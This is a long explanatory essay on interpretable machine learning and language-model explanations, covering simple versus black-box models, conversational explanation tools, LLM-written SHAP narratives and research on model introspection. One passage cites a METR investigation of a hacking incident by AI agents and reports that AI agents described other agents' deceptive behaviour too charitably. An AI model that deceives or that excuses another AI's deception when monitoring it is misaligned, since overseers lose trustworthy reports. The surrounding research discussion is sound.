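Rudin's main example of a simple model matching a complex one is the rule list for arrests, which was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. Rudin argues more generally that limited data usually allow many different models to fit almost equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one. This doesn't guarantee that any particular problem has an accurate simple model.

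The heart attack study is strong evidence for Rudin on one dataset, a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a random person with a past heart attack above a random person without one. The Explainable Boosting Machine and XGBoost both scored 0.8430. TabICL scored 0.8440. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on many tables that makes predictions using a new table's rows as context. TabICL took 19 minutes to make predictions for the test group, while the Explainable Boosting Machine took a tenth of a second. However, plain logistic regression scored 0.8405, which suggests that the survey contains few complex patterns for any model to find.

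Results across many datasets are less favourable. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 tables that ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess based on wins and losses. The *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) lists the Explainable Boosting Machine below the boosted-tree programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Foundation models have since overtaken boosted trees. LightGBM fell from third on the leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025) to 25th of 99 methods by October 2026, when XGBoost was 36th, according to *TabAbax* (2026). The foundation model TabFM had an Elo rating of 1,781 to XGBoost's 1,359, which implies it would beat XGBoost on about nine tables in ten.

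Elo doesn't show how large the wins are. On average, XGBoost fell 17.8% short of the best method for each table, and TabFM fell 6.6% short. With gaps this large, Rudin's claim no longer holds for structured data in general, though it clearly holds for some datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worst when outcomes depend on combinations of many inputs but remain competitive on small tables.

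Readable models also differ in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably indicate which method would do best. A hospital therefore has to try several methods on its own data before concluding that readable models aren't accurate enough.

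For images, Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. A network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the explanation is part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But a neural network computes the similarities, so users can't tell whether colour, texture or lighting made two throats match. The resulting explanation is more informative than a saliency map but much less readable than a scoring table.

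The accuracy gap doesn't undermine Rudin's policy proposals, because they allow for it. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Where the black box is more accurate, the choice between models is harder and depends on how many mistakes people catch by reading the interpretable one.

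### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of such a catch is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), where Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise terms to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model's asthma term lowered the predicted risk, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide who could safely go home, it might have denied these patients the intensive care they needed.

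A 1990s project on the same problem had found the asthma pattern in a set of readable rules. Its most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned others nobody had noticed. With the additive model, doctors could see the asthma term and remove it.

This is a good argument for inspecting models, but a weaker one for preferring readable models to explained ones. SHAP values might well have revealed that asthma lowered the estimates. Rudin concedes that either an interpretable model or an explained one would have exposed a similar problem in a network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicates the type of machine. The advantage of the additive model is that a reviewer can check every term without suspecting asthma first.

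Removing a term may not remove its effect, because other inputs can carry the same information. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's at the cut-off they chose. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points across repeated runs, and deleting every term that involved sex only reduced it to 4.3. Also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced it to 1.0. Just using different cut-offs for men and women worked about as well, and that also works for XGBoost.

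### Whether clear models help people catch mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested the benefits of readable models in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw how much the model added for each input, while others saw only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, all versions predicted the same prices, so any differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

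In the first experiment, 998 participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the workings of the eight-input model guessed worst, so seeing how a model works does not always help people predict its output. Participants who saw the workings of the two-input model followed its advice no more closely than those who used the eight-input model without seeing its workings (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

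The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see this figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices closer to the US median, had the same result. The difference disappeared in the third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. People who were busy reading the numbers probably didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

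The participants were members of the public who spent a short time on one simple model, so doctors who use a scoring table every day might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its coefficients. Similarly, experts found the asthma problem by reviewing a whole model rather than by treating one patient. Readable models seem most useful to people who examine them before deployment. For people making individual decisions, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's workings until they ask for them and warning them about unusual cases.

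### Language models as readers and builders

Reviewing 100 charts is tedious, and a language model can help. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted the curves of additive models into lists of numbers and gave them to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rose or only fell, and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. The older GPT-3.5 read only three of the 75 values correctly, so this ability improved quickly. Current models are far stronger than either.

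GPT-4 also looked for surprising patterns in a model of pneumonia deaths. It pointed out that the predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. It suggested that there might be too few such patients, or that they received more aggressive care, the same mechanism as in the asthma case. A clinician rated the response as accurate and potentially useful. Doctors can confirm from the chart that the risk falls, but they would have to investigate the suggested causes separately.

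A language model might also ignore the chart and repeat what it already knows. To test this, Bordt and colleagues took a model of survival on the Titanic and swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the chance of survival, and called the result counterintuitive. A few examples can't rule out invented descriptions, but a reader can check each description against the curve, which shows completely and exactly what the model does with that input. A reader can't use SHAP values to check a description against the model itself in this way. Researchers have since used a chat assistant for an Explainable Boosting Machine to test whether conversation about these curves improves decisions.

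Singh and colleagues list building interpretable models as one way language models could help explain data. This is especially promising for free text, which has no ready-made columns. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) uses a language model's numerical representations of short phrases to build text models that add up a score for each phrase. Treating "no chest pain" as one phrase avoids scoring "no" separately. The total is easy to check, but explaining why a phrase has a particular score still requires understanding the language model.

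In *CLIPPER*, a system from Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, a language model writes the rules themselves. It sees up to 100 labelled examples and writes one rule as a short piece of code. Ordinary software then tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight:

weight = ½ log[ (p + ε) / (q + ε) ]

Here p is the total weight of the positive examples that match the rule, q is the same for negative examples, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The software then gives more weight to examples that the rules so far get wrong and requests another rule. To classify an example, it adds the weights of all matching rules to a starting value and predicts yes if the total is positive. The language model is not used at that stage, so users can read everything that determines the prediction.

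On five spam and sentiment datasets, with 750 training examples each, CLIPPER's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for a classic algorithm that could use the same kinds of rules. On tables the advantage was much smaller. With 1,200 examples and equal access to the data, CLIPPER's error rate was 22.5% and the classic algorithm's was 23.4%. With 2,000 examples, the classic algorithm did slightly better when it could search the full table. Some of CLIPPER's advantage comes from background knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless labels, CLIPPER's error rate on tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

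The text results compare CLIPPER with other rule and tree learners, so they don't show whether readable rules can match a language model that classifies each text directly. The rules may still be preferable. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. METR's researchers had noticed that AI agents tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably, and they worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for sorting the messages. A pattern can still be biased, but anyone who can read it can look for the bias.

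## Language models that explain another model's predictions

Many hospitals and banks already use predictive models that nobody can interpret, and replacing them isn't always an option. A language model can help the people who work with these models understand their predictions. In some systems it only translates the user's question into a command, while in others it writes the whole explanation or even decides which inputs mattered. The explanation can go wrong in more ways when the language model does more of this work.

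### Why practitioners asked for dialogue

Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 regular users of explanation tools. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and twelve were policy researchers who studied financial models, such as those for loan approval. Singh and colleagues cite these interviews in support of dialogue. All 26 users relied on feature attributions and usually looked at the top five to eight features. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood those of any other method.

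When the interviewers asked what else explanations would need for everyday use, 24 people brought up interactive dialogue themselves, and one more wanted it when asked directly. They disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation (24 of 26) or ask their own questions (23). Many wanted to treat the model like a colleague they could ask to justify a decision. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

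Twenty-four of the 26 interviewees also complained that they couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was. Dialogue alone doesn't solve this, and it could make it worse if a fluent reply seems better supported than a chart. The interviewees had already adopted explanation tools, and they were mostly describing a system they imagined rather than one they had tried.

Lakkaraju and colleagues saw a trade-off for designers. A language model that writes its own replies can be wrong or unpredictable. Scripted replies are more trustworthy, but they take a lot of work to write and may be too rigid for a real conversation.

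### TalkToModel

Some of the same researchers built TalkToModel, the system that Singh and colleagues call Talk2Model, and chose scripted replies. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, use a language model only to understand the question. Suppose a doctor asks what the toy patient's risk would be at age 55:

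1. Before any conversation, the software builds a grammar, which defines every query it can run. The grammar includes operations such as selecting patients, changing an input and ranking features, and it accepts only feature names and values that fit the dataset.
2. The software fills in templates to create 20,000 to 40,000 questions with matching queries. Developers train T5, a small language model, on these pairs.
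3. T5 translates the doctor's question into a query: select this patient, set age to 55, return the probability. The software blocks any token that would break the grammar, so the query can always run.
4. Ordinary code runs the query on the predictive model, which returns 40%.
5. The software puts this number into a prewritten reply that also states which patients and changes it covers.

The system can handle follow-up questions because its grammar has operations that look up the previous query. If the doctor then asks about age 45, the system can apply the change to the same patient. It answers this what-if question correctly because it runs the model again with the new age.

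A question about which features matter is harder, because attribution methods can disagree. TalkToModel runs KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME, then tests each one by adding small random noise to the features it ranks highest:

score for the top k features = average of | f(x) − f(x + noise on those k features) |

The software adds up these scores for k from 1 to half the number of features and picks the method with the highest total. If the totals are very close, it picks the more stable method. This is better than choosing a favourite method, as many of the practitioners surveyed by Krishna and colleagues did. But the score depends only on which features a method ranks highest, so it doesn't measure whether the numbers the method assigns to those features are right.

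The other weak point is translating the user's question into a query. Slack and colleagues had crowd workers rephrase questions about three datasets, and the largest T5 model produced exactly the right query for 63.5% to 76.8% of them. When a question needed a query structure absent from the training data, the model was right 24.1% to 51.2% of the time. A wrong query still runs, so the user gets a correct answer to a different question and has to notice this from the wording of the reply. Even so, healthcare workers answered more questions correctly with TalkToModel than with a dashboard.

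### The Explainability Assistant

Newer language models can do this translation without special training. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the Explainability Assistant, set up to explain a decision tree that predicts heart disease. For each message, the software sends a general-purpose language model the user's question, part of the conversation and a description of twenty functions. One function returns the tree's prediction for a patient, and another computes SHAP values.

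The language model replies with a list of function calls and a short note on what it is about to do. The hospital's software runs the functions and displays the results in fixed templates. The language model never receives the results, so it can't misquote or embellish them. The company that runs the language model also receives no patient records, apart from anything the user types.

The language model can still call the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six models, most of them small or fast versions, on 343 conversational turns. The best, Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts, chose the right functions and arguments in 89.8% of cases, and the worst, Kimi K2.5, in 72.0%. Ambiguous requests caused many of the errors. When a user hadn't specified a patient, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without saying so. The template would then show an accurate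 result for the wrong patient. The interface displays the function calls, so a careful user could catch the mistake.

The design also has drawbacks. A language model that can't see the results can't point out a strange one, such as a SHAP value showing that asthma lowered a patient's risk. One participant in the user study complained of getting ranked tables when asking for the single most important factor. Fixed templates also don't stop a doctor from misreading a Shapley value as the answer to a what-if question.

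Most of the five participants found the assistant easier to use than a dashboard, but one named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat, as the model that predicted heart disease. Someone who makes this mistake could trust a small decision tree because the chatbot seems clever.

### Free narration

A simpler design is to give the language model an attribution table and have it write the explanation. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (2024), for example, the prompt contains each feature with its SHAP value and an instruction to write an explanation in user-friendly language. The language model can choose which features to emphasise and suggest why they might matter, but it can also contradict the table.

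In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens. They trained predictive models on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each dataset. Five language models then explained each prediction. Their prompts included the person's details, averages for people with favourable predictions, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. A sixth language model extracted the claims from each explanation, which the researchers compared with the original data.

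| Language model | Feature value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Direction means whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. In 86% of the direction errors, the narrative presented a feature that had lowered the risk as a reason for the bad outcome. In the employment data, for example, one to five years of experience always lowered an employee's predicted risk. GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases and wrote that greater experience goes with stability. Because more women than men had one to five years of experience, its narratives gave the right direction for the most important feature for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

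The predictive model sometimes flagged a student as at risk of failing even though all three top features favoured the student. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described strengths as weaknesses, and told students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past. Some narratives also cited a student's poor health as a reason, although according to the prompt the predictive model didn't use health. Citing health is the same mistake as citing cholesterol for the toy patient.

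These errors are worse than random ones because they tend to occur where the predictive model departs from common sense. A weak language model might well report that asthma raised a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, which would hide the pattern that doctors needed to find. Stronger language models make this mistake much less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented 3% of helpful features as harmful, compared with more than half for the two small models. Newer models are probably even better.

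Software can also catch many of these errors before anyone reads the narrative. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) adapted a check from *How good is my story?*. A language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative, ordinary code compares them with the SHAP table, and the model that wrote the narrative receives a list of mistakes to fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 in 100 to 6 after one revision and 3 after a second. He and Martens had deliberately started from a weak set of narratives, so there was plenty of room for improvement. When they added another language model to improve the flow, the narratives' ranking of features by importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

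*Explingo* instead uses a language model to grade the narratives for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Checking the narratives against the table seems safer where possible, because a grading model could accept plausible mistakes that it would also tend to make.

### An error that the check misses

The SHAP table for the toy patient gives 40 points to angina and 20 to age. Suppose a language model writes, "Age added 20 points, so a younger patient would have 20 points less risk." The first half matches the table, but the second half is false, because the same patient at 55 would get an estimate of 40%, which is 30 points lower. The language model's explanation treats an average contribution as the effect of changing one input.

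The check by He and Martens would pass this sentence, which names the right feature, describes the patient's age correctly, gives the right direction and ranks age second. The mistake is in the inference introduced by "so". The SHAP table can't be used to detect it because the table doesn't show what the model would predict if the inputs changed. A system that allows such sentences should run the predictive model again for each one, as TalkToModel does.

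Narrated attributions can also confuse attribution with causation, as *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns. If a painkiller stopped the toy patient's chest pain and the doctor updated the record, the model's estimate would fall from 70% to 20%, but the patient's heart would be no healthier. In ordinary prose, it is easy to move from "angina accounts for most of the estimate", which describes the model, to "treating the angina will remove most of the risk", a medical claim that no attribution method supports.

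### Inferring the important features from examples

Researchers have also asked language models to work out for themselves which features are important. In *Are Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered copies of a case, together with the predictive model's outputs, and asked which features affected the output most. They replaced the feature names with letters, so GPT-4 had to rely on the numbers. The method resembles LIME but uses GPT-4 instead of a regression.

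For a neural network, perturbing the features GPT-4 chose changed the prediction about as much as perturbing those chosen by gradient methods or LIME. For a logistic regression model, whose coefficients provide a known correct answer, gradients and LIME with 1,000 samples matched that answer almost perfectly, and GPT-4 did worse. GPT-4 matched it better than SHAP did, but SHAP isn't designed to reproduce this answer, because its values depend on the patient's inputs as well as the coefficients.

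With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 identified the top feature in every case in a credit dataset but in only 1.1% of cases in a dataset about reoffending, where several features were about equally important and GPT-4 tended to list them alphabetically. Showing it more examples made its answers less faithful, whereas LIME improves with more samples. Current language models would surely do better, but they can also write code that runs LIME on thousands of samples, so there is little reason to have them estimate feature importance by reading a list of examples.

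Language models had even less information in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Walmart gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of 28 facts about a shopper's history with a product, such as how often they bought it. The language models estimated whether the shopper would buy it again and cited three of the facts as reasons. The researchers did not give them the predictive models' outputs, so the study tested whether sensible reasons happened to match what those models used.

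The researchers replaced the three cited features with typical values and measured how much worse a predictive model then ranked the products. On one grocery dataset, replacing the features chosen by TreeSHAP lowered a ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.084, while replacing those chosen by GPT-4o raised it by 0.032. GPT-4o did better on another dataset, and an improved prompt helped in some settings, but neither language model reliably matched attributions computed from a different kind of predictive model. Each dataset had only 100 shoppers, so small differences are weak evidence.

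The language models were much better at wording their reasons than at choosing them. In 3,599 explanations, the models' numbers almost always matched the data, and about 95% of the kinds of reason they mentioned matched the facts they had cited. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the features by a tested method and leaving only the wording to the language model. They acknowledge that a fixed template might do the wording equally well.

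### What ratings of explanations measure

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, compared many combinations of predictive model, attribution method, language model and prompt. They forecast one French household's weekly electricity use with three opaque models and SARIMAX, a classical statistical model with readable coefficients. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3-8B explained the forecasts in response to eight styles of prompt. For the opaque models, the language models received SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated the 660 explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, helpfulness, and relevance to lay readers and to experts.

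Explanations averaged 4.28 with SHAP attributions, 4.28 with LIME attributions and 4.24 without attributions. Attributions significantly improved only the rating for relevance to experts, where they accounted for 2% of the variation. The choice of language model accounted for 50%. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama's 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two judges, which may have raised its score.

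Explanations of SARIMAX received the lowest ratings. When the prompts included no attributions for any model, they averaged 4.10, compared with 4.16 to 4.39 for the three opaque models, although SARIMAX forecast better than two of them. Lukassen and colleagues call this an interpretability paradox and suggest that statistical coefficients may be harder for language models to put into plain words. But they list the prompt contents as performance figures, the forecast, the input values and any attributions. If that list is complete, the prompts didn't include SARIMAX's coefficients, so the result can't show that interpretable models are harder to explain. All the explanations also concern three weeks in one household, so the 660 ratings provide less evidence than the same number from more varied cases would.

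Ratings like these can help a developer choose a language model or a prompt. For example, the highest-rated prompt, which combined several drafts, used seven times as many tokens as a plain request and gained only 0.09 points. Ratings can't show that an explanation is faithful to the predictive model. Explanations without attributions scored 4.49 for accuracy, almost as high as those with SHAP (4.53) or LIME (4.57), although the language model had no information about which inputs drove the forecast. Any reasons it gave were guesses based on general knowledge about electricity use. The judges checked the text against the information in the prompt, which a sensible guess wouldn't contradict.

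For the same reason, equal ratings don't show that SHAP and LIME are equally good. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart attack study, LIME ranked the inputs much less accurately than KernelSHAP, but a clear description of LIME's ranking would probably have earned the same ratings. Lukassen and colleagues note that the quality of explanations is often only weakly related to how well people perform with them. They didn't test whether anyone made better decisions with DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

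## Language models explaining their own answers

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no attribution table to check the explanation against. Researchers can judge whether to believe the explanation from how the model generates it and from experiments in which they know the true reasons for a model's answers.

### How a model generates a self-explanation

Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot the toy patient's record, asks whether the patient has heart disease, and gets the answer "Probably yes". If the doctor then asks why, the software runs the model on the whole conversation, and the model again predicts one token at a time to write a rationale, such as "The patient has chest pain on exertion and is over 60." No step looks up why the model answered "Probably yes". A different model that had no part in the answer could read the same conversation and write the same rationale.

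The doctor could also ask for a score for each important input. The chatbot might write "angina 70, age 30", which looks like SHAP output. But SHAP computes its scores by running the model on changed records, while the chatbot writes "70" because it is a likely token after "angina".

Unlike a rationale written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer. But the model also has the record as input, so it may base its answer on something in the record that the chain of thought omits. Researchers test for this by deleting parts of the reasoning or planting hints in the question.

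Self-explanations can still be useful. Models write them token by token, but they produce their answers the same way, and those are often right. A self-explanation carries information about the computation behind an answer only if that information is available while the model writes the explanation and what the model writes depends on it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this dependence "grounding", meaning that the report would have been different if the internal property had been different.

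Information about how a language model produced an answer could be available to it in two ways when it explains that answer. In most language models, attention lets the computation for each new token use the activations of earlier tokens, which are the numbers the network computed for them at each layer. The model also uses the same weights for the answer and the explanation, so training could have taught it to describe its own tendencies.

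### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such explanations are an illusion. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation of an AI system's output, in the usual technical sense, represents facts about the process that produced it. LIME and SHAP are examples.
2. When a user asks a language model to explain an output, the model just runs again and predicts more text.
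3. The training data, weights and activations involved in the output are not accessible to the model as information it can draw on in this second run.
4. The text therefore can't reflect the process that produced the output, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar adds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation is still not grounded in the mechanism. Sarkar proposes calling such texts "exoplanations" because they remain outside the process they are meant to describe.

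If the first step requires access to a model's internals, Sarkar's own examples don't meet that requirement. LIME and KernelSHAP don't use the model's weights or activations, but their results are informative because they depend on what the model does. A self-explanation could be informative for the same reason.

The second step is correct, but the third doesn't follow from it. Sarkar states the third step conditionally, saying that if the information is inaccessible, the explanation can't reflect it. Attention gives the second run access to earlier activations, but experiments are needed to determine whether models can use them to describe their own processing. One clear case of a model doing so would refute the claim that accurate self-explanation is theoretically impossible. Still, nothing in ordinary text generation guarantees that an explanation is grounded, which is reason enough not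 to trust self-explanations by default.

Sarkar's main example of harm is the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it wrongly assured them that they were. This was more a failed fact-check than a failed self-explanation, but it shows how a confident second answer can reassure people about a wrong first one. Sarkar suggests that chatbots should say they can't explain their own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against the answer. This would suit the doctor quite well, because a doctor can assess a claim like "chest pain on exertion is a sign of heart disease" regardless of what caused the model's answer.

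### Reporting known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested self-reports by giving models preferences that the researchers had chosen at random. They made up 100 characters, each with one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight w between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and Macbeth always chose the condo with the higher total:

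total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute, adjusted to a common scale. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height was −80, he strongly preferred low ceilings.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The training examples never mentioned the weights. The researchers had the trained models make new choices and used a regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimates matched the intended weights well, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, so that the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

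In a second round of training, the models saw correct reports for half of the characters, and the team tested them on the other half. For the final test, which covered the models' native preferences, the models first practised reporting on all 100 original characters. The team then gave them 100 new characters they had not been trained on, so they had to decide for themselves what someone like Jean Valjean would want.

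| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reports by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control. The original models had never learned the random weights, and their reports were almost unrelated to those weights, so common sense can't explain the accuracy in the next two rows. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

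The rise from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o's native preferences is the most relevant result for ordinary use, because nobody had trained those preferences into the model for the experiment. The share of the variation in the actual weights that the reports accounted for rose from about a fifth to about half. But common sense could explain some of this accuracy. When a model chooses a cereal for a shopper, its preferences probably resemble most people's, so an outsider might guess them fairly well.

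The weights are also a global explanation. They work because the random preferences were simple sums. If a chatbot behaved like the toy model, where the effect of age depends on angina, even an accurate average weight for age could mislead a doctor about this patient.

Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might have separately taught the models to prefer low ceilings for Macbeth and to say that Macbeth prefers low ceilings. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) investigated this by repeating the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internals they could examine. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices followed the intended weights closely (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the match between choices and intended weights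 had risen to 0.92 and the match between reports and choices to 0.83, although the team had never trained the model on reports. So a model can acquire a preference well before it can describe it, and a user who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether it had reached the second stage.

The team then compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. It averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, which suggests that the accurate models drew partly on the same stored preferences for both tasks, as grounded reports require. Because the ranges overlapped, the method can distinguish groups of models but can't confirm that a single model's reports are grounded, let alone that a single explanation is.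 Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well, but with ordinary training they never learned to report them accurately.

### Whether a model can explain itself better than others can

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to look for signs. Philosophers call this privileged access. If language models have it, their self-explanations can contain information that no outsider could get from their answers. If they don't, their self-explanations are likely to be right mainly where a well-informed guess would be, and wrong where the model's reasons are unusual.

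*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write. A model could also succeed by self-simulation, internally working out the answer it would give and then describing that answer. This requires a kind of privileged access, but it doesn't reveal why the model would give that answer.

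*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that models learned to describe a target model's internal features and to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on what causes its answers. One replaced some of the target's activations with those from a different input. The other removed a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question. The explaining model had to say whether the target's answer would change and what it would change to. The target here was Qwen3-8B.

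| Explaining model | Replaced activations, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained copy of Qwen clearly explained Qwen better than Llama did. The bottom row, for untrained Qwen, matters more to people using ordinary chatbots. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. Qwen's access to its own computations was of little use until it was trained to report them.

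The advantage may also come from being similar to the model being described, not from being that same model. In the test on describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, two close relatives of that model did about as well as the model itself (77.0 and 77.1 out of 100, compared with 76.2). Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 after the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Part of what looks like self-knowledge is therefore compatibility with the model being described, which another model can acquire.

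Other experiments have found no advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and related knowledge, comparing each model's stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to them. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements didn't track its own probabilities any better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

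Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, studied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. A model can sometimes write a sentence and then correctly say whether its temperature was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that the model's report follows the style of the sentence, which any reader can also see. Song and colleagues would call a process introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

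By that standard, a doctor gains little by asking the chatbot whether age affected its answer, because running it again with a different age takes about the same effort and is more direct. To be useful, a self-explanation has to offer something more, such as a factor the doctor wouldn't have thought to change.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a more positive finding, that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without special training, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. These results seem to support that conclusion.

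### Tests that alter a model's activations

A more direct test of access is to change a model's activations without changing the text. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, added a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as oceans, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

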